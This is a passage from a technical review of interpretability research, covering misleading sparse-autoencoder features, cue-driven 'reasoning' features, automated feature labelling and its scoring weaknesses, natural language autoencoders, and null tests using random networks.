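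Another feature, in layer 18, has a label about the word "Morocco" but also fires on "morsel" and "morals". A third, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", correctly fires on exposure to loud noise and to new ideas, but it also fires strongly when a photographer adjusts the exposure of a picture. The word has a different meaning there, which a feature for hazards would have to use context to detect. The feature would work well as a detector for the word "exposure". The researchers point out that it may combine several concepts, or that its label may be wrong.

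Some features depend on context, but not always in a way that fits their label. One labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fires on words that follow "cup of" or "drank", including "poison" in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone. A layer 17 feature for coffee and its origins fits its description better, firing on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa".

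Layer 18 has five features with coffee in their labels, and the team tested whether the labels distinguish them. For each feature they wrote ten words or phrases to suit its label, measured all five features on all fifty, and rescaled the activations to make the features comparable. Each column below is one list of ten:

| Feature (short label) | Wine and coffee list | Coffee terms list | Experiences list | Cafés list | Culture list |
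|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks, wine and coffee | **0.48** | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Coffee and related terms | 1.89 | **2.02** | 1.45 | 2.50 | 4.16 |
| Coffee experiences | 3.38 | 1.81 | **0.86** | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 2.58 | 1.15 | 1.81 | **4.18** | 3.35 |
| Coffee's cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | **1.09** |

If the labels described the features well, the bold number would be the largest in its column, but this is true for only two of the five lists. The test is a little unfair because the lists overlap. The one for cultural significance includes "Coffee as ritual" and "Espresso diplomacy", and any coffee feature might reasonably fire on those. The terms also had no surrounding sentence, so a feature that needs "cup of" was less likely to fire. Even so, someone choosing between these features by their labels would often choose the wrong one.

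A few features fire with no visible connection to wording or meaning. One labelled as being about climate change fires on 97% of all tokens. Others fire most strongly on the marker that opens every text, where their activation can be orders of magnitude higher than on ordinary words. For example, a feature labelled as being about weight loss has an activation of 100.5 on that marker.

Ronge and colleagues say that their examples are not representative. They describe three features with fairly abstract labels (sadness, hypothetical statements and lists) that fired much as the labels suggest. The study therefore shows that misleading features exist and are easy to find, but it does not measure how common they are. It covers one model and one collection of SAEs. The strength of the coffin and Morocco firings appears only as shading, so readers cannot judge whether a higher threshold would have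 removed them.

### How spelling gets into features

A tokeniser has a fixed set of tokens, and words without a token of their own are split into pieces that other words may share. Every "coff" enters the model as the same vector, whichever word it belongs to. Language models like Llama process text from left to right, so at "coff" the model has only the earlier text to help predict whether the word will be "coffin". In the test passage, the sentences about coffins come after the ones about coffee, so coffee may have been a reasonable prediction the first time "coffin" appeared. An SAE trained on the activations at single tokens has to reconstruct the activation at "coff" too, and a feature for the piece itself is a simple way to do it.

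The way a tokenizer splits a word also affects where a feature fires. In tests by Ronge and colleagues, every coffee feature that responded to "cappuccino" did so only on the token "app", which has nothing to do with coffee by itself.

How strongly features depend on particular tokens varies by layer. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each feature's total activation falls on its 30 most activating tokens. In Gemma 3 4B, this share was lower in the middle layers than in the early layers, which mostly process the words themselves, or the late layers, which prepare the choice of the next token. The coffee features fit this pattern, as the one automatically labelled "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins" is in layer 1 and the "coff" feature is close to the output. But the Morocco feature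 is in layer 18 of 32, so choosing a middle layer does not remove the problem. Features that reappear when training is repeated can also have this problem, although they respond to parts of words less often than features that vanish.

### Choosing features by contrast

The way researchers search for features can also favour surface cues. To find features for a behaviour such as reasoning, they usually collect texts with and without it and look for the features whose activations differ most. Ma and colleagues reproduce this method by taking each feature's highest activation in each text and computing Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread:

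$$d = \frac{\bar a_{reasoning} - \bar a_{other}}{s_{pooled}}$$

Suppose one feature fires exactly when a text backtracks (abandons a plan and tries another), which happens in 20% of the reasoning texts and 1% of the others. A second feature fires on the word "let", which appears in 70% of the reasoning texts and 20% of the others. If every activation is either 0 or 1, $d$ is about 0.65 for the first feature and 1.16 for the second. The second feature ranks higher because "let" is more common in reasoning texts than backtracking is. The same would happen with any word, phrase or formatting habit that is sufficiently more common in one collection than the other.

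Ma and colleagues tested how often this happens in 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. The main results cover 14 of them, from two Gemma 3 models and a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning texts were hard mathematics problems with written-out solutions and general questions answered step by step. The other texts were ordinary documents from the Pile, a large public collection. For each combination, the researchers kept the 100 features with the highest $d$. The average $d$ of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04, so they separated the two kinds of text reasonably well.

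### Inserting cue words into ordinary text

The researchers then tried to activate these features without any reasoning. For each feature, they found the tokens and short sequences on which it fired most strongly, and inserted a few of them into ordinary texts of 64 tokens. They tried several ways of doing this:

- putting three tokens at the start, spreading them through the text, or replacing random words with them;
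- inserting two pairs of tokens or one sequence of three;
- inserting tokens together with the words that usually come before them.

They compared activations with and without the insertions, again using Cohen's $d$, and classified each feature by the largest effect that any of these methods produced. Out of 100 features in each combination, the numbers were:

| Effect of the inserted words | Average over 14 combinations | Range |
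|---|---|---|
| Large ($d$ of 0.8 or more) | 44 | 23–66 |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12 | 6–16 |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18 | 14–25 |
| Negligible or not significant | 26 | 10–55 |

The paper's headline figure, that 45–90% of features respond to inserted words, includes small effects. Using the largest effect from several methods also raises the numbers. A large $d$ here means that activation rose a lot compared with ordinary text, but it may still be below the level typical of reasoning.

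Scattering a few words through an unrelated text had a large effect on the activation of more than 40% of the features. A feature that detects reasoning should barely respond to these words. The experiment shows that the words are enough to activate such features, but the features may also respond to other things.

### Imitations and paraphrases

The features that did not respond to inserted words might have been the real reasoning features. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these from each combination, 248 in total, and had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples. Gemini saw a feature's strongest tokens and some of the reasoning texts that activated it, and proposed what the feature might be detecting. It then wrote two kinds of text to test the idea:

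- *Imitations* contain the proposed pattern but no reasoning. One counts as a false positive if it activates the feature at more than half of its highest level on reasoning texts.
- *Paraphrases* keep the content and reasoning of a text that strongly activated the feature but change its vocabulary, sentence structure or style. One counts as a miss if the activation is less than a twentieth of that highest level.

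Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop early once it had three successes of each kind. None of the 248 features passed, and Gemini classified 236 of them as false leads with high confidence. Many responded to phrases that open an explanation, such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out". Others responded to the formal style of a textbook problem, with phrases like "We are given". Inserting single words had not revealed these patterns because they depend on a longer phrase or a style of writing.

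These results are strong evidence that none of the features detects reasoning in general. They are weaker evidence of how often the features would fail in practice, because Gemini was searching for failures and had several attempts. A feature could fail on a few texts written to make it fail and still be right on most ordinary ones. Gemini also made the final classification, so the result depends partly on what it counts as reasoning. Running the same procedure on features for concrete things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, would help show whether any feature can pass it.

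"Reasoning" is also a broad concept, and a model may have no single direction for it. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to individual features chosen by contrast. They accept that information about reasoning could be spread across many features or take a form no single direction can express, and that one feature could mix a verbal cue with some aspect of reasoning.

### Why sparsity may favour the cue

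Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features for cues. They describe the activation vector of a reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", the same in every reasoning text, and $g$ is everything else about the reasoning, which points in a different random direction each time. The vector $g$ has an average squared length of 1 and is spread evenly over $k-1$ directions. Suppose the SAE already has a perfect dictionary, with one feature for each of the $k$ perpendicular directions. The L1 penalty then shortens each component $x_i$ of the activation to

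$$z_i = \mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,\max(|x_i| - \lambda/2,\; 0),$$

so it removes any component smaller than $\lambda/2$.

Let $a$ and $b$ both be 1, so the cue and the rest are equally large, and spread the rest over 100 directions, so that each of its components is typically about 0.1. With $\lambda$ = 0.4, the penalty shrinks every component by up to 0.2. The cue drops from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. Most of the other components are smaller than 0.2 and become zero, so the rest keeps only about 1% of its squared length. The theorem in the paper shows that the surviving amount shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. TopK has a similar effect, since a few active features cannot represent a signal spread over hundreds of directions.

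This differs from absorption, where a more specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs. Here, the diffuse part of the signal is lost even though the dictionary contains all the right directions, because no single component of that part reduces reconstruction error enough to outweigh the sparsity penalty.

The argument assumes that reasoning, apart from its cues, has no direction that is consistent across texts. If the model did have one, the SAE could keep it as easily as it keeps "wait". The theorem therefore explains why SAEs would favour cues if reasoning is diffuse, but does not show that reasoning is diffuse. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments and do not claim that it describes how SAEs actually train.

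### Whether a higher threshold helps

A simple remedy would be to ignore weak activations. In the Anthropic studies, features such as the one for Arabic script were less specific when they fired weakly. Likewise, among the sentences about coffee at four levels of relevance, the feature fired most strongly on those most clearly about coffee.

An activation threshold can only remove errors that are weaker than the correct firings, and a feature that detects a word will often respond as strongly to the word in the wrong context as in the right one. The "exposure" feature, for example, fires strongly on photography. The imitations written by Gemini counted only if they activated a feature to at least half of its highest activation on reasoning texts.

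A higher threshold also causes more misses. Many of the active features in Karne's study were not far above their thresholds, so raising the thresholds would remove some errors but also some correct firings on a rare script or an unusual wording.

### Features for whole passages

Training on longer passages might help if training on single tokens encourages features for single words. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) average a model's activations over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens and train the SAE on the averages. Their Mean-Chunk design reconstructs the average it receives. Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, with the model processing each chunk separately. Neighbouring chunks usually share a subject but not their exact wording, so predicting one from the other favours features for the subject. A third design, Joint-Chunk,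 combines reconstruction and prediction.

The team trained all three on layer 21 of Qwen3.5 9B, with 65,536 features and an average of 128 active at once. For comparison, they trained two token-level SAEs on the same billion tokens. One was an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, and the other, called Temporal, is trained to activate similar features on neighbouring tokens. A language model classified 1,000 random features from each dictionary, with the dictionary's design hidden. It classified 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk features as having a consistent meaning beyond any simple rule about wording, compared with about 17% of the features in each token-level SAE.

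To test the features on reasoning, the researchers used five narrower concepts: explaining a cause, planning, backtracking, working out the consequences of an assumption, and generalising from examples. For each concept, a language model wrote 500 passages. The team used 400 to choose one feature from each SAE and kept 100 for testing. They set each feature's cut-off so that it would fire on at most 5% of ordinary documents. The language model then wrote two new versions of every test passage:

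- The *cue-free* version keeps the type of reasoning but avoids the usual words. For backtracking, this could be someone who finds a route blocked and tries another, with no "wait" in the text.
- The *cue-only* version keeps the words but not the reasoning, as in a request to wait by the entrance.

The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the passages with cue-free backtracking, while the token-level features detected less than 5%. With 100 passages, the margin of error on the 66% is about 9 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

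The results across all five concepts are less impressive. Wang and colleagues average the share of cue-free passages that a feature detects with the share of cue-only passages that it correctly does not fire on. A feature that never fired would score 50%, because it would miss every cue-free passage but be right about every cue-only one. BatchTopK scored 46.6%, Temporal 25.9%, and three versions of Joint-Chunk between 59% and 64%. Joint-Chunk is therefore only moderately better than a feature that never fires, and both token-level SAEs are worse. Temporal's score means it fired on at least 48% of the cue-only passages on average.

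The test's design accounts for some of this difference. The researchers told the language model to keep words that had triggered the token-level features out of the cue-free passages and to put such words into the cue-only passages. They gave no such instructions for words that trigger the chunk-level features. They defend this by saying that people searching for examples of reasoning most need the ones without obvious cues. That is a reasonable use case, but an equal comparison would target each SAE's own triggers, as Ma and colleagues did for each feature.

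The scoring also matters. A token-level feature counts as detecting a concept if it exceeds the cut-off on any one token, so a single "wait" can be enough. When the team averaged the token-level features over chunks of 128 tokens after training and reset the cut-offs, the share of cue-only passages that the BatchTopK feature for backtracking correctly ignored rose by 24 percentage points, but the share of original passages it detected fell by 31 points. Temporal's results changed by no more than 5 points.

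Temporal detected more of the original passages than any other method. Those passages still contained the usual cues, so a token-level feature may be a better choice than a chunk-level one when the wording is predictable. A chunk-level feature also has only one activation for the whole chunk, which makes it harder to tell which words caused it to fire.

The chunk-level designs did better at matching passages that share a subject but few words. The task was to match a passage to another from the same document, with at most 10% vocabulary overlap, among 749 candidates. Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for Temporal. This test compares complete sets of active features, so it shows that the dictionary as a whole represents a passage's subject. That is possible even if no single feature matches a concept that people would name.

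## How features get their labels, and how a wrong label can score well

A dictionary can have a million features, too many for people to interpret by hand, so language models write most of the labels. The label "references to coffee", on a feature that fires on "coffin", came from Neuronpedia, which relies on automatic labelling. Researchers usually score the labels automatically too. A high score can be misleading because it depends on which texts the test includes.

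### From activating texts to a label

The method was first applied to neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe what neurons in GPT-2 models respond to, and then to score the descriptions. OpenAI said in an announcement, reprinted by AI Singapore (2024), that the vast majority of these descriptions scored poorly and that people wrote better ones than GPT-4 did.

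Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline for SAE features. It has four steps:

1. Run 10 million tokens of web text through the model and the SAE, and record where each feature fires.
2. Pick 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature fires. Show them to Llama 3.1 70B, with the firing tokens marked and their activations listed.
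3. Ask for a short description of what the passages have in common. This is the label.
4. Give the label to a judge, which is also a language model, and measure how well the judge can predict where the feature fires in other passages.

Some features drop out at the first step of labelling because they fire too rarely in the sampled text. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 30% fired fewer than 200 times in the sample and 15% never fired. When the sample was closer to the SAE's training data, those shares fell to 15% and 1%. Features that depend on more than 32 tokens of context are also unlikely to get a good label.

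### What the scores measure

Bills and colleagues introduced *simulation*. The judge reads the label and predicts how strongly the neuron or feature will fire on each token of a passage. If $s_t$ is the prediction for token $t$ and $a_t$ the true activation, the score is their correlation,

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)(a_t-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}},$$

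where $\bar s$ and $\bar a$ are averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations.

Paulo and colleagues argue that most of the information is in whether a feature fires at all, since it fires on very few tokens. They therefore propose tests with yes-or-no answers, which need less computation. In *detection*, the judge reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, each passage has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether the feature fires on those tokens. Two other tests don't use a judge. *Embedding* uses a small text-comparison model to measure how similar the label and the passage are, and *surprisal* measures whether the label helps a language model predict the passage.

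To compare the tests with human opinion, the team had people rate how well 81 labels fitted a total of 700 passages:

| Test | Correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | $676 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | $3,600 or more |
| Detection | 0.59 | $588 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | not given |
| Embedding | 0.32 | about $50 |

Detection and fuzzing miss different mistakes. Detection does not test whether a label identifies the right token within a passage. Fuzzing can give a high score to a label that names the right tokens but not the contexts in which they activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both.

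Simulation tends to score labels too highly when they are too broad. EleutherAI, the research group that developed the pipeline, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. Suppose we test this label on 15 passages of 100 tokens each. Five contain "don't stop", five contain "bus stop", and five contain no "stop" at all. If every activation and prediction is 0 or 1, the label predicts ten firings and only five occur, yet the correlation between predictions and activations is 0.71. Without the five "bus stop" passages, it is 1. Standard simulation tests use a feature's strongest passages plus some random ones, and random passages rarely contain cases like "bus stop".

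### Labels from the strongest examples

Many pipelines show the labeller only the passages that activate a feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues tested this on more than 500 features, comparing it with sampling passages from the whole range of activations. They scored each label on 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not.

Labels written from the passages that activated a feature most strongly were concise and specific. They were better at ruling out passages that did not activate the feature, but they often failed to cover weaker activations. Labels written from passages across the whole range of activation covered more of the weaker activations and scored higher on average, but some were too vague to be useful. If the researchers had tested the labels only on the strongest passages, they would not have seen that the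 first kind often missed weaker activations.

The same problem arises when a feature has several triggers. Suppose 80% of a feature's firings are on coffee and 20% are on coffins, but its strongest examples are all about coffee, so the labeller writes "coffee". In a detection test on passages from the full range of activations, the judge correctly classifies 80% of the activating passages and nearly all of the others, for a score of about 0.90. In a test on the strongest passages, the label scores close to 1. Nobody would suspect a second trigger from either score.

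### A different pattern in every dataset

The strongest examples also depend on the collection of text searched. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, before researchers applied SAEs to language models on a large scale. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an older Google language model, and examined the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given neuron in the last layer.

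Neuron 221 responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs when it was tested on questions from the website Quora. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have found a clear interpretation of the neuron and been confident in it.

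To see how common this was, two people read each set of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen it. Some sets were the top sentences for a neuron, some were the top sentences for a random direction in the activation space, and some were random sentences:

| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both readers found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron's strongest | 25 | 80% |
| A random direction's strongest | 33 | 82% |
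| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The result for random directions is more troubling, because nobody would expect a random direction to stand for a concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute it to how BERT's activation space arranges sentences. Sentences with similar content lie close together, so the ten that lie furthest in any direction often come from the same cluster. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the cluster changes with the collection. The results also depended on the reader, as some found patterns nearly three times as often as others.

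The study did find some consistent directions. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron's range for 23–30% of word–neuron pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. This happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still far more than would be expected in all four by chance.

SAE features are probably less prone to the original form of the illusion because they can be inactive across a whole collection of text, whereas a BERT neuron has ten strongest sentences in any collection, however irrelevant they are. Paulo and colleagues also found that labels scored about equally well whether or not they came from the text used to train the SAE. But the labeller still has to generalise from the texts it is given, and the Serbian experiments showed that a feature can behave differently on other languages and scripts.

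### Balanced tests and rare features

Detection tests usually contain about equal numbers of passages that do and do not activate the feature. In ordinary text, a typical feature activates on very few passages, less than 0.01% of the total according to Paulo and colleagues.

Take a feature that fires on 0.1% of texts, ten times as many as that. Suppose that a judge with the label is right about 90% of the texts that activate the feature and 90% of those that do not, so the label scores 0.90. In a million ordinary texts, the results would be:

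| | Feature fires | Feature silent |
|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 900 | 99,900 |
| Label does not fit | 100 | 899,100 |

The label fits 100,800 texts, but the feature fires on only 900 of them. As a detector of whatever the label describes, the feature has 90% precision but about 0.9% sensitivity. For a feature that fires on 0.01% of texts, the sensitivity would be about 0.09%.

In general, if the feature fires on a share $q$ of texts, and the label fits a share $h$ of the activating texts and a share $f$ of the others, the feature fires on

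$$\frac{q\,h}{q\,h + (1-q)\,f}$$

of the texts that the label fits. When $q$ is tiny, almost everything depends on $f$. For the feature above to fire on half of them, $f$ would have to be about 0.09%, which a test with 100 silent passages cannot measure. If $f$ were 1%, the label would still have a 37% chance of making no mistakes on those 100 passages, even though the feature would fire on only about 8% of the texts that it fits.

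Balanced tests save a lot of computation, because a random sample of 10,000 texts would contain only about ten that activate this feature, and there are millions of features to test. Balanced scores can also be useful for comparing labels under the same conditions. Some of the 10% error may come from the judge, since a judge using a base rate of one half may accept doubtful passages that it would otherwise reject. But a score of 0.90 does not mean that the feature will fire on 90% of the texts its label describes. A better test would include passages that fit the label but do not activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of silent passages needs more work.

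### Neurons with high-scoring labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, searched for exactly such passages. Of roughly 300,000 neurons that Bills and colleagues had labelled in GPT-2 XL, about 1,700 had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues took 300 of these at random and tested each label in two ways:

- GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covers and wrote a sentence around each. The neuron should fire on all of them.
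- The researchers searched a large collection of text for phrases on which the neuron fires, and GPT-3.5 decided whether the label covers them. It should cover all of them.

On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that their labels covered, and the labels covered 50% of the phrases on which the neurons fired. Huang and colleagues call these figures precision and recall because they treat the label as a prediction about the neuron. Earlier sections treated the neuron as a detector for the concept, which makes the same figures its sensitivity and precision. One neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Randomly assigned labels scored zero on a combined measure of the two figures, so the real labels did contain information.

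The simulation scores did not show which of these labels were accurate. Their correlation with the combined measure was −0.1, but all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong label can get a perfect simulation score. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The test uses five of the neuron's strongest passages and five random ones. If "2001" appears in a share $n$ of passages, the chance that the test includes it is

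$$1-(1-n)^5 \approx 5n .$$

When $n$ is 0.1%, the test would miss the mistake 99.5% of the time. When the researchers instead write sentences for everything the label covers, half of the sentences contain "2001", and the neuron does not activate on those.

This test is stricter than one on ordinary text, because rare instances of a concept count as much as common ones. A neuron that recognises the most common colours but not "magenta" might do better in practice than its score on this test implies. Even so, these labels were the top 0.6% by the standard score.

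Using several neurons did not solve the problem. A probe trained on the 16 neurons whose labels were most similar to a given description reached an F1 score of 0.73. A probe trained on 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so the labels were not much help in finding the relevant neurons. The researchers also found no evidence that individual neurons influenced the model's predictions in the way their labels implied.

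SAEs were meant to improve on neurons, and they do by the usual scores. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for SAE features scored significantly higher than labels for neurons, even when they counted only the most active neurons on each token. But SAEs trained on random networks can also get high label scores, as the next section describes, so higher scores do not show that the features match concepts.

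### Letting the labeller run experiments

Testing a label on new examples can show whether it is too broad. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates this with GPT-5. GPT-5 reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly, proposes four possible descriptions, and writes a test sentence for each. The system runs these sentences through the model and reports the feature's activations to GPT-5, which then accepts, rejects or revises each description. The final label can combine several accepted descriptions, which suits features with more than one trigger. PRISM (2025) also gives a feature several descriptions.

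One feature in Qwen3 4B was labelled "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but it did not fire when GPT-5 tested it on "won't" and "don't". Its new label describes only the ending of "can't". GPT-5 also confirmed that a feature in Gemma 2 2B responds to locks in computer code, but found that it does not fire on "He turned the lock on the door."

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with ordinary Neuronpedia-style labels, also written by GPT-5, on ten random features from each of four layers in three models. They used two tests. In the first, a language model wrote sentences from the label alone, and a sentence counted as a success if the feature reached at least half of its highest activation in the original ten passages. The second was simulation on new passages. The averages over the four layers were:

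| Model | New sentences that activate the feature, ordinary label | With SAGE | Simulation score, ordinary label | With SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 31% | 64% | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 4B | 17% | 40% | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 42% | 72% | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The ordinary labels had fairly good simulation scores, but fewer than a third of the sentences written from them strongly activated the labelled feature. The same features responded about twice as often to sentences written from SAGE's labels, so insensitive features can't explain all the failures. Many of the ordinary labels must have been inaccurate or too broad.

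SAGE's gains are much smaller on simulation. The first test favours SAGE because its labels come from repeatedly writing sentences and checking whether they activate the feature, which is almost exactly what the test measures. The test also rewards narrow labels. A label that described only one of a feature's triggers could score 100%, since the test does not check which other texts activate the feature. The experiment covers only 40 features per model, and each round of testing takes about 26,500 tokens, so labelling a dictionary of a million features would take a lot of compute.

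### Features that resist a short label

Some features have no good short label even after testing. SAGE describes one Qwen feature as firing on "Darmstadt", "hamstring", "Armstrong" and lower-case "amnesty", but not on "Amsterdam" or "hamster". No ordinary concept covers this list. The labeller may have missed something, the feature may combine unrelated triggers, or it may track something real that people have no word for.

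Using a more capable model to write the labels does not seem to help much. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels scored little better than Llama 3.1 70B's, and that both were about as good as a person's. Showing the model more passages raised scores slightly, and asking it to reason step by step made no significant difference. SAGE improved the labels by letting GPT-5 test its guesses, and Bills and colleagues had earlier improved theirs by having GPT-4 look for counterexamples. Labelling therefore seems to be limited more by the evidence available to the model than by its ability to interpret that evidence.

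A feature can also look meaningless to a labeller that sees only inputs but be easy to describe by its effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. The texts that activate it have no obvious common property, except that a word about reputation is likely to come next. Its label had a detection score of 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5. In their experiments on this layer, features with low fuzzing scores tended to be slightly easier to describe by their effect on the output.

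If a feature is mixed, its activating texts should fall into groups that each have a good label. SAGE finds such features, and the combinations of concepts that Leask and colleagues found in large dictionaries would also produce them. The "Darmstadt" feature may be an example, or its words may share something in their spelling or tokenization that the description does not capture.

An alien concept is the hardest explanation to establish, because the others must be ruled out first. A good candidate would reappear in other training runs, affect the output consistently, and remain unexplained after both grouping and experiments. None of these labelling studies tests for that combination, so a low label score is not evidence that a model uses concepts foreign to us. Ordinary language can also be too imprecise to describe features. Huang and colleagues point out that even "years between 2000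 and 2003" is ambiguous, because it could include or exclude 2000 and 2003.

### Describing the whole activation

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that does without a dictionary of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first receives an activation vector $h$ in place of a token and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second, which has only the early layers up to the one under study, reads the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises

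$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2,$$

where $R(z)$ is the second model's reconstruction. The text takes the place of an SAE's list of active features.

Starting from untrained copies produces nonsense, so the researchers first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 of what a model might be processing at a given point in a text. The descriptions then typically account for 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and after further training they account for 60–80%.

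The descriptions can suggest explanations that a fixed list of features might not. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the team to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. A description of a text about Korean history may name a king or a book that the text does not mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent study, gives Anthropic's figures for the Opus 4.6 version, in which 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about names and 24% about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise users to look for general themes and give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.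 Deleting a true claim harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to identify individual errors.

These checks apply only to claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Users are usually more interested in claims about what the model is computing, which have no original to compare against. The model that writes the descriptions could also add inferences that are not in the activation. An SAE's encoder is much simpler and less able to do this, although a labeller can still misinterpret the SAE's features.

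The independent study tested whether training pushes the descriptions towards the truth. Its researchers trained one system on Qwen2.5 7B in the normal way, and another that started from deliberately false summaries:

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance before joint training | 61% | 33% |
| Explained variance after joint training | 70% | 68% |
| Accurate claims before joint training | 21% | 0.08% |
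| Accurate claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

As with detection and simulation, a description could score well on reconstruction without being true. The two systems reached nearly the same reconstruction quality, although over 99% of the second system's claims were false. Joint training also made the normal system less accurate.

One likely reason is that a few correct details account for most of the score. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a system that began with only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that word, still explained 67% of the variance. The false statements may also vary with the text in a way the second model learns to decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their descriptions by paraphrasing and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most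 of the information was in the meaning of the words. But a false statement keeps its meaning in translation, so this test would not show whether the second model relied on false claims.

The independent study used a small model and 20,000 documents, and its normal system was much less accurate than Anthropic's, so its figures may not apply to larger systems. It also found that training removes some errors. When the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting summary, it disappeared from the descriptions after about an eighth of the joint training, presumably because a sentence that never changes does not help distinguish one activation from another.

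Natural language autoencoders also take a lot of computation. Joint training on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and writing 500 tokens about every activation becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The unreviewed post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* proposes adding a reward for factual accuracy during training, and reports that this makes the descriptions more truthful without losing the information needed for reconstruction. The reward checks for exact matches with the text, so it can discourage invented names but cannot verify claims about the model's own processing.

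## Tests against random networks and random dictionaries

Labels for SAE features often score well, but the same procedure might also give high scores when there is nothing to discover. A *null test* checks for this by running the procedure on a system that has learned nothing. Suppose 80% of the features from a trained language model have a label score above 0.8. If only 5% of the features from an untrained model score that high, a high score is good evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. If 75% do, a high score is almost no evidence, because it is only about 1.07 times (80/75) as common in the trained model as in the untrained one.

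Some researchers train an ordinary SAE on a language model with random weights, to test whether the SAE's scores depend on what the model learned. Others keep the trained model and fix part of the SAE at random values, to test whether the scores depend on what the SAE learned.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three kinds of altered model:

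- *Re-randomised* models have random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In one version the researchers also randomised the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. In another they kept the trained embeddings.
- *Untrained* models have Pythia's original weights from before the first step of training.
- *Noise* models keep the trained weights but receive a new random vector every time a token appears, so the same word never has the same input twice.

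For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features and then judged the labels, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise version were close to chance. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. The results also held for SAEs of different widths and for some trained on ten times as much text.

The label scores therefore depend on the activations containing consistent information about the text, and they collapse without it. They do not measure whether the model has learned to use that information. They can also be insensitive to the quality of the SAE. On Pythia 1B, a very small SAE with four active features per token reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard one, but its labels scored about the same.

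Many of the features from random networks respond to a single token, whatever it means:

| Model | Token | Where the feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, layer 12 | "trainers" | tennis coaches, medical training devices, running shoes |
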